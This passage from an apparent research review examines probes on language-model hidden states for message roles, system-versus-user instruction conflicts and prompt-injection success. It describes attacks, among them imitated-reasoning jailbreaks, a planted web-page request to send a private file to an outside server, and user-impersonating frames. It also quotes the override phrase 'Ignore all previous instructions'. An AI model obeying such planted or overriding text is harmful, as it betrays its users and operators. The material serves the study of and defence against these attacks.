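To measure how the role signal changes with position, a researcher could take neutral passages of perhaps 200 tokens, wrap each one in the five role tags, and place them after 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of earlier text. All five versions of a passage would follow the same earlier text. The researcher would train one probe at 1,000 tokens and test it at every depth, and train further probes at each of the other depths.

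| Probe trained at 1,000 tokens | Probe trained at the tested depth | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The role is still readable in the same way |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The role is still readable, but in a different direction |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | A linear probe can no longer read the role |

The second outcome is a real possibility. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) makes the general point in its title. If it occurred, a monitor using a probe trained on short texts would report role confusion even if the model still distinguished the roles.

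A passage's depth in the context and its distance from its role tag need separate tests. A passage at token 64,000 can come right after its tag or at the end of a 10,000-token tool result. The earlier text should also vary between neutral web pages and real agent sessions, because a long stretch in one role's style may shift the probe's scores by itself. The experiment would take fairly little compute, because the model can process the earlier text once and reuse the stored results for every passage.

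### Adherence in long conversations

Models become worse at following instructions as conversations grow longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models on simulated conversations of 50 turns. The user set constraints on the replies, such as "All responses must be snarky", and another model judged whether each reply complied. With one constraint set in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by 38% with three constraints set at the start, and by 63% when the user added constraints one at a time. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% with a single constraint.

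Some of these declines have simple explanations. A reply counts as correct only if it meets every active constraint, so a model that follows each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, would meet all three only 51% of the time. The researchers also used a sliding window when a conversation exceeded a model's context length, and this could have removed the original constraint from the input.

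Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, found a decline over much shorter conversations, in which users add, change and withdraw rules. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 88.7% of the active rules in the first turn and 65.3% in the eighth.

The longest conversations are in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), which used the system message to give seven models characters such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000. The conversations ran for more than 100 rounds, and each model's longest was 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long, well within its context window. The models gradually returned to their default behaviour. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies in character from ordinary replies had fallen by 41%.

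None of these studies probed hidden states, and their results do not show that role information fades. In the first two, the rules come from the user, so a model could break them all without confusing a user message with a system prompt. SEQUOR also offers some evidence against a general failure to follow instructions late in a conversation. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, even at turn 41, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, although it then tended to fall faster than it had after the first turn.

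Later text cannot affect the hidden states of a system prompt at the start of the context. If the application leaves the beginning of the context unchanged, those states are exactly the same after 100 rounds as after one, and a role probe would give the system prompt the same Systemness each time. But later tokens can vary in how much they draw on the system prompt, and they might lose the content of the instruction, its source, or both.

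Length alone doesn't explain the persona results either. Models lost their assigned characters faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed the character, and this difference remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens. Ordinary tasks apparently lead the model to answer more as it would without a persona, which could happen even if it still represented the persona as a system instruction.

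Varshney and Yadav also show that a model can keep track of which rules are active and still apply ones the user has withdrawn. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the active and withdrawn rules. In conversations like those in its training data, it got the full list right in 92% of turns, but it applied withdrawn rules 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the original model. Further training on examples of this mistake reduced the rate to 4%, while accuracy on the list was still 89%.

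Reminders could help separate these explanations. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B broke a word limit in the second and third turns, then complied again after a reminder in the fourth. The recovery might mean that the original rule had faded, or only that a recent instruction outweighed the competing ones. A more informative test would put the same reminder in a system, user or tool message at increasing depths. If the role tag made a large difference to compliance early on and none at 50,000 tokens, the model's use of role information would have weakened, and probes on the same conversations could show whether the information was still present.

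## Whether role scores predict obedience to the system prompt

To find out whether role scores have any bearing on obedience, researchers record the scores before the model replies and compare them with what it then does. The word "predict" has three meanings in these comparisons:

- **Across prompts.** One model receives many different conflicts between a system prompt and a user message. The scores predict obedience if they pick out the conflicts that the user wins.
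- **Across wordings.** One request stays the same while its style or the text around it changes. The scores predict obedience if the model carries out the request more often when it scores higher for a trusted role.
- **Across models.** Some models may have roles that are easier to decode than others. Decodability predicts obedience if those models also follow their system prompts more often.

The tests across wordings have all used attacks, so they measure obedience to text that should have little or no authority. Only the tests across prompts have directly measured obedience to the system prompt.

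### A benchmark of contradictory instructions

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of conflicts between system and user messages. Each prompt combines a task, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with two constraints that no reply can satisfy together. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five. A program checks which constraint the reply satisfies.

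The benchmark has 100 tasks and six pairs of conflicting constraints on language, capital letters, word count, sentence count, and the use and frequency of keywords. For each task, each constraint in a pair appears once in the system message, which gives 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. The table shows how often six models from 2024 satisfied a constraint given alone, and how often they satisfied the system message's constraint when the user contradicted it.

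| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, system message insists on its constraint | Average over all conflict set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
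| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The first three columns cover short prompts, and the last also includes longer, more realistic ones. On average, no model followed the system message in even half of the conflicts, although all of them could usually satisfy the same constraints when each was given alone.

Much of the outcome depended on the constraints themselves. Geng and colleagues measured this by putting both constraints in the user message and calculating

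bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the model satisfied each constraint. A bias of 0.5 means that it satisfied one constraint three times as often as the other, and many of the measured biases were larger than that. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more than ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving keywords out to putting them in. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) added in the published version of *Control Illusion* that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the system and user roles did.

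Models sometimes pointed out that the system and user instructions conflicted and still followed the user. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the conflict in 20% of its replies, and in those replies it followed the user 38% of the time and the system prompt 31% of the time. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12% of its replies and followed the user in fewer than 1% of those. Mentioning the conflict doesn't show that a model knew which instruction came from which role.

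### Role scores on 160 conflicts

Ye and colleagues ran 160 conflicts from this benchmark through gpt-oss-20b. They collected hidden states before the model began its reply, calculated the ratio of Systemness to Userness, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. They did the same with two simple measurements and with shuffled labels.

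| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ratio of Systemness to Userness | 0.74 |
| Average length of the hidden-state vectors | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Role ratio with shuffled labels | 0.52 |

The ratio avoids one weakness of the separate scores. Both come from the same softmax, so for a single token the shared total cancels:

Systemness / Userness = e^(z_system − z_user)

where z is the probe's raw score for a role. The ratio therefore stays the same if the researcher adds other roles to the probe's list or removes them, whereas each separate score would change. It also keeps growing with the difference in raw scores when one of the probabilities is already close to 100%.

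If the ratios form two bell curves with the same spread and each side wins half of the conflicts, an AUC of 0.74 means that the best cut-off would classify about 68% of conflicts correctly. That is better than chance, but the ratio is a weak basis for a monitor because it would misclassify about a third of conflicts.

The sample is also small, at 160 conflicts. If the model followed the user in half of them, the 95% range is roughly 0.66 to 0.82 for the role ratio and 0.51 to 0.69 for vector length. The role ratio is probably the better predictor, but how much better is uncertain. These ranges assume that the 160 cases are independent, although the benchmark has only six pairs of constraints. An evenly spread sample would contain about 13 conflicts for each pair in each arrangement.

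The bigger problem is the lack of a baseline that uses only which message contains which constraint. Suppose a model favors one constraint in each pair, so that it follows the system message 80% of the time when that message contains the favored constraint and 20% of the time when the user message does. A classifier given only the placement of the constraints would have an AUC of 0.80, with no information about how the model represents roles. Role scores depend on wording, so they could reflect some of the same information. Token count would capture it only when the constraints changed the length of the prompt.

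A newer benchmark suggests that this baseline could be strong. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 kinds of conflict, each in several styles of wording. A classifier given only the kind of conflict, its direction and the two styles predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 77% for gpt-oss-20b, 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. All three exceed the 68% estimated above for the role ratio, but the comparison is loose because the conflicts differ and some of the styles explicitly told the model to ignore earlier instructions.

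Researchers could test this by comparing conflicts that use the same pair of constraints in the same arrangement, so that only the task changes. If the role ratio still separated cases where the model followed the system prompt from cases where it followed the user, the choice of constraint could not be the reason. The 160 cases suggest that role scores in gpt-oss-20b contain some information about which formatting instruction the model will follow, and that prompt length doesn't fully explain this. They don't show that the same holds in other models, or in conflicts over safety rules or private data.

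### Attacks with imitated reasoning

The evidence across wordings covers more trials and a wider range of outcomes. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues attached each of the 313 passages of imitated reasoning described earlier to a harmful request that gpt-oss-20b should refuse. They also tested a version of each passage reworded as ordinary prose, for 626 trials in total, and grouped the trials by the passage's CoTness. The attack succeeded in 9% of trials in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between.

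That rise could come largely from mixing two kinds of passage. The ordinary-prose versions have low CoTness and usually fail, while the reasoning-style versions have high CoTness and succeeded against gpt-oss-20b more than 80% of the time. Even if CoTness were unrelated to success within each kind, the success rate would still climb across the CoTness groups, because the share of reasoning-style passages climbs too. Plotting a separate curve for each kind would show how much CoTness predicts beyond the style of the passage.

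Partial rewording provides a finer test, because it produces intermediate values of CoTness.

| Change to the passages | Fall in CoTness | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 4 points | 3 points |
| The most typical two-word phrase | 14 | 19 |
| The five most typical two-word phrases | 19 | 19 |
| Syntax | 37 | 35 |
| Everything | 59 | 51 |

Success and CoTness fell roughly together, which is harder to explain as a mixture of two groups. However, the success figures may not all come from gpt-oss-20b, because the paper's table gives 61% for the unchanged passages and 10% for full rewording, the same as the paper's averages over six models.

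### One request in 212 frames

The larger experiment used gpt-oss-20b as an agent that could run commands on a computer. The user asked it to summarise a web page that contained a planted request to send a private file to an outside server. The request appeared in the 212 frames described earlier. Of these, 73 explicitly stated where the text came from, 42 borrowed message headers from other models' chat templates, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 gave no hint of a role.

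Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, each with a randomly chosen frame and one of ten Wikipedia articles. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest-Userness group.

A frame that attributes the request to the user might work for reasons unrelated to the role score. A logistic regression separates the two by including both Userness and the role that the frame declares:

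log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the frame says "user") − 0.64 (if it says "tool")

Frames whose declared role is "assistant" are the reference category, so the equation adds no term for them. The equation gives the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 0.1 rise in Userness raises the log-odds by 0.601, which multiplies the odds by e^0.601, or about 1.8. This multiplier is the same for any declared role and any starting point, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

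| Declared role | Userness 10% | Userness 20% | Userness 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 33% | 47% | 84% |
| Assistant | 17% | 28% | 70% |
| Tool | 10% | 17% | 55% |

For a frame with the word "user" and a Userness of 20%, the log-odds are −2.16 + 1.20 + 0.84 = −0.12, which gives odds of 0.89 and a probability of 0.89 / 1.89 = 47%. At 10% Userness, the odds are 0.49, lower by the same factor of 1.8.

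The coefficient has a standard error of 1.30, so the 95% range for the factor is about 1.4 to 2.4. The calculation accounts for similarity among trials with the same frame, which matters because there were fewer than five trials per frame on average. Userness also predicted success within the frames that attributed the request to the user, so the score is unlikely to reflect only the frame's stated attribution.

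With Userness held fixed, changing the declared role from "tool" to "user" still raises the log-odds by 1.48, as much as raising Userness by 25 points. So the score doesn't capture everything that affects the agent's behaviour. The missing factor could be a part of the role representation that a linear probe at the middle layer can't detect, or something else about the frame, such as whether the request looks like a quotation.

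This design controls for the request far better than the comparison across the 160 conflicts controls for their constraints. But it uses only one request, one model and ten web pages. A frame can also change more than the apparent speaker, such as by embedding the request in program data, which may both lower Userness and make the request harder to recognise as something to act on. A regression also can't show whether Userness causes the obedience.

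### Tests by other researchers

Two other groups have tested whether similar scores are related to attack success. Yu and colleagues found the direction in hidden states that separates instructions from data in simple prompts, then applied it without retraining to 192 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The agent followed the planted instruction in half of these runs.

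| Layer | AUC for telling hijacked runs from resisted ones |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | near 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.817 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.727 |
| 24 | 0.835 (95% range 0.772 to 0.893) |

The direction came from prompts with no attack outcomes, so it can't have been fitted to what successful attacks look like. It separates instructions from data, so it is not strictly a role score. The runs also contained different tasks and attacks, so a direction that responded to how direct or forceful an attack was might predict well too.

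Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model, they placed 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts in the same template, a user message with a trusted task followed by external content. They recorded whether the model's response carried out the attacker's instruction. Four of the signals have different aims from role probes:

- The attention measure compares how much the last token attends to the external content and to the trusted task, using attention units that react to attacks.
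- The exposure probe predicts whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection.
- The injection probe separates prompts with an injection from clean ones.
- The concept readout checks which words, such as "fake" or "injection", the hidden states would make the model more likely to produce.

The role score is the average Systemness over up to 16 tokens of the external content. The table gives the AUC for telling attacks from harmless text, separately for successful and failed attacks.

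| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention measure | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role score (Systemness) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Injection probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The injection probe and the concept readout gave higher scores to attacks that failed, perhaps because obvious attacks are easy both to detect and to refuse. The role score was higher for attacks that succeeded, as expected if external text gains influence by resembling a system message. The attention measure was also higher for successful attacks, and it separated them from failed ones considerably better than the role score did.

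None of these figures directly compares successful attacks with failed ones. We can estimate that comparison if the scores for successful attacks, failed attacks and harmless text form bell curves with the same spread. The estimated AUC is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B))

where A is the AUC for successful attacks, B is the AUC for failed ones, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. For the role score, this gives about 0.72 on Qwen and 0.56 on Gemma. For the attention measure, it gives 0.87 and 0.81. So the role score would do about as well on Qwen as it did on the 160 conflicts, and on Gemma it would do little better than chance.

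The choice of attacks may have favored the role score. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that added a passage presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. The wording of that passage alone could raise Systemness. But only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen were replacements, compared with 234 of 569 on Gemma. Since the role score's advantage on successful attacks was much smaller on Gemma, the replacements are unlikely to explain the result on Qwen.

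Gupta and Tembey adapted the agent trials rather than replicating them, and they call the adaptation exploratory. In the agent trials, the planted text was in a tool result, and Userness measured how much it resembled a user message. Gupta and Tembey used Systemness instead because their planted text was already inside a user message, and system is the next role up. But Systemness in gpt-oss-20b depended mainly on position, and nobody has checked whether that is also true of these two models. Reporting Userness for the same tokens would show whether the result depends on the choice of score.

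### Comparing one model with another

No published study has measured both how well probes decode roles and how well models follow the system prompt across a large set of models. The closest comparison within one family uses the two gpt-oss models, which Ye and colleagues tested in separate experiments.

| Measurement | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Userness of user text inside tool tags | 87.6% | 85.2% |
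| Fall in Userness caused by the tool tags | 12.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Success of ordinary injections | 26% | at most 2% |
| Success of injections with imitated reasoning | 56–70% | 56–70% |

The last row gives the range for all the models in the experiment. Both gpt-oss models represent user-style text in a tool result mostly as user text, but the smaller one followed ordinary injections at least 13 times as often, even though the tool tag had a larger effect on its scores. Ye and colleagues would explain this by saying the larger model recognises familiar attacks. The last row fits that explanation, because the larger model's resistance largely disappeared when the attack took an unfamiliar form.

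Role scores can predict obedience within each model without explaining differences between models. For example, a second model that is less likely to comply with any request might have a constant of −5.16, instead of −2.16, in the regression equation from the agent trials. A rise of 0.1 in Userness would still multiply the odds of sending the file by 1.8 in both models. But with a frame that says "user" and a Userness of 50%, the first model would send the file 84% of the time and the second 21%, entirely because of the constant.

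Behavioural comparisons cover more models, but most don't include role scores. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models, which followed the system message in 10% to 96% of conflicts with the user message. To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers subtracted the rate at which each model followed the same instruction when both instructions were in the user message.

| Model | Change from using the system message |
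|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

The three models at the bottom followed an instruction less often when it was in the system message. Role probes could help show whether these models can tell the roles apart, but Ye and colleagues report role scores for only one of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b. Gemma-3-27B is a useful reference point because its template has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. Placing the instruction in the system message had almost no effect on this model.

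The altered models from *ASIDE* come closest to a controlled comparison because they start from the same base model but separate instructions from data to different degrees. Rotating the data vectors cut average attack success across six base models from 14.7% to 4.9% on the text part of BIPIA and from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set from StruQ. Segment embeddings, which made the distinction between instructions and data no easier to decode in later layers than in the standard version, had almost no effect on average. These results support a link between decodability and behaviour, though only across three designs.

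### A study across models

A proper test would require training the same role probes on perhaps 30 open-weight models from several families. Researchers should measure decodability by how far a tag shifts the probe's raw scores when the text is in another role's style. Accuracy on neutral text would be a poor measure because most models may score close to 100%. Researchers should also include the tokens that close a message, where some models seem to keep the tag information.

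A measure of obedience should account for how willing each model is to carry out the request at all. When Edelman and colleagues tested attacks that impersonate the user, they also recorded how often each model carried out the same requests when the user really made them. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed 43.2% of the requests planted in tool results and 65.5% of those from a real user, so it obeyed the tool result about two thirds as often as the user. Claude Opus 5 obeyed the two about equally often (29.7% and 28.6%), though it looks safer than Sonnet 5 when only the planted requests are counted. A study of roles should use the ratio of these two rates for attacks and, for system prompts, the kind of difference that Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculated.

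Eight models would be too few to test whether role scores predict obedience to the system prompt. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation would have to exceed 0.71 with eight models, 0.44 with 20 and 0.36 with 30. Models from one family also share data and training methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Newer and larger models may have higher role scores but obey better for other reasons, such as more training against attacks.

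Comparing versions of a single model would avoid much of this. Researchers could train one base model on increasing amounts of instruction-hierarchy data and save a copy at each stage. They would then measure the tag's effect on each copy's hidden states and behaviour, using conflicts and attacks absent from the training data. If adherence improved while the effect on hidden states stayed the same, the training would have changed how the model uses role information or taught it to recognise attacks. If the two rose together in several base models, decodability would be a more plausible explanation for why some models obey their system prompts better than others.

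## Probes that read which instruction will win

Role scores predicted the winner of conflicts between system and user instructions in gpt-oss-20b with an AUC of only 0.74. A researcher who mainly wants to know the winner can instead train a conflict-outcome probe, which takes a hidden state from before the reply and predicts which of two contradictory instructions the model will follow.

| | Role probe | Conflict-outcome probe |
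|---|---|---|
| Input | The hidden state of each token in a message | The hidden state of the last token in the prompt |
| Label | The role tag around the message | The instruction that the reply goes on to satisfy |
| Meaning of high accuracy | The source of the text is readable | The outcome is readable before the reply begins |

The model computes the first word of its reply from the last prompt token's hidden state. If the reply will open with a curly bracket because the model is about to write JSON, a format for structured data, that hidden state has to contain this information. We should therefore expect high probe accuracy.

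It also doesn't show that the model recognises roles. As with role scores, a preference for one constraint could be enough to explain it. If a model writes JSON whenever anyone asks for it, the probe only has to detect which message contains the JSON request.

### Recognising a role and deferring to it

Suppose the system prompt says to answer only in English, and the user asks for an answer in French. The model recognises the operator's role if its hidden states distinguish the operator's message from the user's. It defers to that role if it then gives the operator's instruction priority because of its source, by answering in English.

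| | Answers in English | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the system prompt | The operator's rule takes priority over the user's request | The model represents the rule as the operator's but does what the user asks |
| Does not recognise it | The model treats both as equal requests and happens to favour English | The model treats both as equal requests and follows the later one |

Both French answers break the hierarchy, but they need different remedies. A clearer role signal might help a model that doesn't recognise the system prompt. A model that recognises it and still follows the user has to learn which role takes priority. A benchmark would count the English answer in the bottom row as obedience, although the same model would disobey if the operator asked for French and the user for English.

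A conflict-outcome probe could be accurate in all four cells. Its label is the column, and nothing in its training identifies the row.

### An early signal in Llama-3.1-8B

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained conflict-outcome probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using an enlarged version of the benchmark by Geng and colleagues. Each of the 120,000 prompts contains two contradictory constraints, ranked in one of four ways. The first puts the higher-ranked constraint in the system message and the other in the user message. The other three put both in the user message and attribute them to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority.

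The probes predict whether the reply will satisfy the higher-ranked constraint, the lower-ranked one or neither. The AUC exceeded 0.89 in every setting. It climbed steeply through the early layers, levelled off near layer 10 of 32 and later dipped slightly. Zeng concludes that the model forms its decision early, and that the signal appears earlier and is stronger for system-user conflicts than for social conflicts.

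An AUC of 0.89 is less impressive here than it sounds. Zeng pools the three outcomes into one "micro-averaged" AUC, for which 0.5 is the wrong baseline when some outcomes are much more common than others. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy the lower-ranked constraint and each of the other outcomes accounts for 10%. A probe that ignores its input and always gives those percentages assigns a score of 0.8 to 80% of the true labels but to only 10% of the false ones. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

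0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

But such a probe would score the same at every layer, so the steep rise in scores across layers is better evidence of a real signal than how high the scores are.

Zeng also found that the probe directions for the three social framings were similar to one another but nearly orthogonal to the direction for system-user conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore handle the two kinds of conflict separately. But the social prompts all put both constraints in one message, which could account for some of the difference.

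A second analysis measured how much each constraint contributes, through attention, to the raw score of the reply's first token. If C_A is the total contribution of the higher-ranked constraint and C_B that of the lower-ranked one, then

share of A = C_A / (C_A + C_B)

Totals of −1 and 3 give shares of −0.5 and 1.5. Zeng interprets opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected the conflict.

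| Measure | System and user | Majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked constraint has at least as large a share | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| Shares have opposite signs | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Higher-ranked constraint has the positive share, among prompts with opposite signs | 10.9% | 71.7% |

(The paper describes all three rows as percentages of all prompts, but in the last row that would be impossible for the majority framing.)

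The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?*, which gives 17% instead of 25.6%, concludes that the model "notices these conflicts but lacks a stable rule to prefer the system", which would be a failure to defer. Opposite signs are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a request for English should lower the score of a French word even in a model with no representation of roles. The shares are also ambiguous, since totals of 1 and −3 give the same result as totals of −1 and 3.

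Finally, Zeng tried to give the system prompt the strength of social cues. The steering vector was the average hidden state for majority-minority conflicts minus the average for system-user conflicts. Zeng tested it on a question about the capital of China, with one message asking for fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Strong steering shortened the reply whichever message asked for brevity. Zeng describes this as stronger instruction following regardless of role, but a vector that only shortens replies would have the same effect.

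### Forty-one conflicts in eight models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied behaviour and hidden states together. They tested each of their 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON and plain English, in four conditions:

- **A:** one constraint in the system message and only the task in the user message
- **B:** one constraint in the user message and no system message
- **C:** opposing constraints in the system and user messages
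- **D:** both constraints in the user message

Conditions A, B and D each have 4,100 prompts (41 pairs × 2 arrangements × 50 tasks). Condition C repeats its prompts in 25 combinations of system and user wording, which brings the total across all four conditions to 114,800 prompts per model.

In conditions A and B, every model complied at least 94% of the time, so the constraints themselves were not too hard. The differences between models in the previous section are values of what the researchers call the System Authority Delta:

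SAD = (system compliance in condition C with plain wording) − (rate at which the first constraint wins in condition D)

The researchers sort the models into three groups by this value. It is clearly positive for Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B, which they call "hierarchy-respecting", and clearly negative for Qwen2.5-7B and the two Llama models, which they call "anti-hierarchy". It is close to zero for Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B.

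The groups also reacted differently to wording. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", compliance with the system prompt fell to 2% or less in both Llamas, but there was no similar drop in the hierarchy-respecting group. Adding a claim of absolute priority to the system prompt raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

A SAD far from zero in either direction is some evidence of recognition, because it means that an instruction's placement changes the model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B therefore probably distinguishes the two messages to some extent, even though it followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. But it may be responding to something other than role. Condition D puts the constraints side by side in one message, while condition C separates them with a message boundary, so a model that simply favours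 the latest message could also have a negative SAD.

How often a model comments on the conflict is a poor predictor of how it resolves it. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of its replies but had an SAD close to zero, while Gemma-4-31B had the highest SAD and commented in only 4.1%.

### What an accuracy of 0.97 measures

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three kinds of linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token, using data in which each side won half the time.

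| Method | How it chooses a direction | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average state when the system wins, minus the average when the user wins | 0.81 | 14 |
| Mass-mean | The same difference, corrected for how states vary within each outcome | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | Weights fitted to the labels | 0.92 | 20 |

With shuffled labels, the probes scored 0.49 to 0.50. The previous section's classifier, which used only the features of the prompt, is a stronger baseline. It scored 0.80, almost as high as the difference in means and 17 points below the best probe.

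Even this baseline may be too weak. It is a logistic regression that adds up separate weights for the conflict and the arrangement, so it can't learn that an arrangement favours the system in one conflict and the user in another. That pattern could arise if a model always prefers JSON to plain text and numbered lists to bullets.

| Conflict | Arrangement | System asks for | User asks for | Winner |
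|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | JSON | Plain text | System |
| Format | 2 | Plain text | JSON | User |
| List | 1 | Bullets | Numbers | User |
| List | 2 | Numbers | Bullets | System |

The system instruction wins half the time in each conflict and half the time in each arrangement. The regression therefore scores 0.50, no better than chance, while a lookup table of each combination of conflict and arrangement would score 1.00. Geng and colleagues showed that real models have strong preferences of this kind, so a lookup table of all 82 combinations would be a fairer baseline for the 0.97.

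Tests on two other models strengthen this concern. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes did well when trained and tested at the same position, apparently even at the end of the system message. The user's instruction hasn't appeared by then, so the hidden state can't contain a decision between the two instructions. But it does contain the system's constraint, and a probe can learn from that which constraints usually win.

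The best results for these two models, 0.951 and 0.930, also come from positions inside the reply, so they aren't predictions made before it. For Qwen, the position is the last generated token. The results are 20 and 16 points above the models' baselines.

Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of constraint. Mass-mean probes trained on one category and tested on another had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. A general signal that the system message will win should have transferred much better.

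### A direction that reads well and steers badly

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tested whether the directions they found could change which instruction Llama-3.1-8B followed. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each test covered both arrangements of each conflict, with 96 samples per arrangement and 768 replies in total. They counted compliance only among coherent replies, because one setting had scored 28% even though 98% of its output was repetition.

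| Vector added at layer 12 | System compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Mass-mean, the best at separating outcomes | 0.156 |
| A probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

The best-separating direction barely raised compliance, and it caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes quadrupled compliance and did better than a single logistic regression trained on all four conflicts, even though the two directions were similar.

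A direction can be good for reading and bad for steering. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers that share a large random variation, and the first is slightly higher when the system instruction wins. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the variation, so the direction (1, −1) separates the outcomes very well. But adding (1, −1) to the hidden state also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the outcome and may be needed for something else, such as fluent text. The three probing methods did find very different directions in Llama, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30.

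The successful vector's effect also depended on which instruction the system message contained, so the vector doesn't simply mean "follow the system". At strength 7, compliance reached 0.85 when the system instruction was to write plain English and the user instruction was to write JSON, but stayed near zero when the two were swapped. Tense instructions showed the same pattern, with compliance of 0.95 in one arrangement and near zero in the other. The vector may be partly pushing the model towards particular kinds of output. The checker also passed some outputs that didn't follow the instruction. When told to write about saving money in the present tense, the steered model used the future tense, and the checker accepted this because it found no past-tense verbs.

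### Overwritten tasks, and signals before the reply

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, an ICLR 2026 workshop study, applied conflict-outcome probes to prompt injection. The probes distinguish a model carrying out its original task from one carrying out an injected instruction. The signal generalised across models, attack templates and injected tasks, and to established benchmarks such as StruQ. Steering along a single direction made models stick to the original task more often.

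Preferences for particular formats could explain the results for the 41 conflicts, but such broad transfer is harder to explain that way. The label is still the task that the model carries out, though, so a successful injection could mean either that the model mistook the injected text for its user's request or that it represented the source correctly and ignored it.

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to tell whether a response satisfies a single constraint, such as a word count. Accuracy was near 0.5 before the response began and 0.85 to 0.95 during it. The near-chance accuracy isn't evidence that probes can't read a model's decision about its own reply in advance. The data pair prompts with correct and incorrect responses, partly from existing datasets, and a model's hidden states can't contain information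 about a response that someone else wrote and that the model hasn't yet read.

### Registering an injection and acting on it

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a label that doesn't depend on what the model does. Its exposure probe, mentioned in the previous section, is trained to detect an injection in an agent's latest tool result. In eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probe reached AUCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from its training data. The researchers chose each model's best layer on the same test data, which inflates these figures somewhat. The position and length shortcuts that Kale and Vishwanath found in injection probes could also contribute to the high AUCs.

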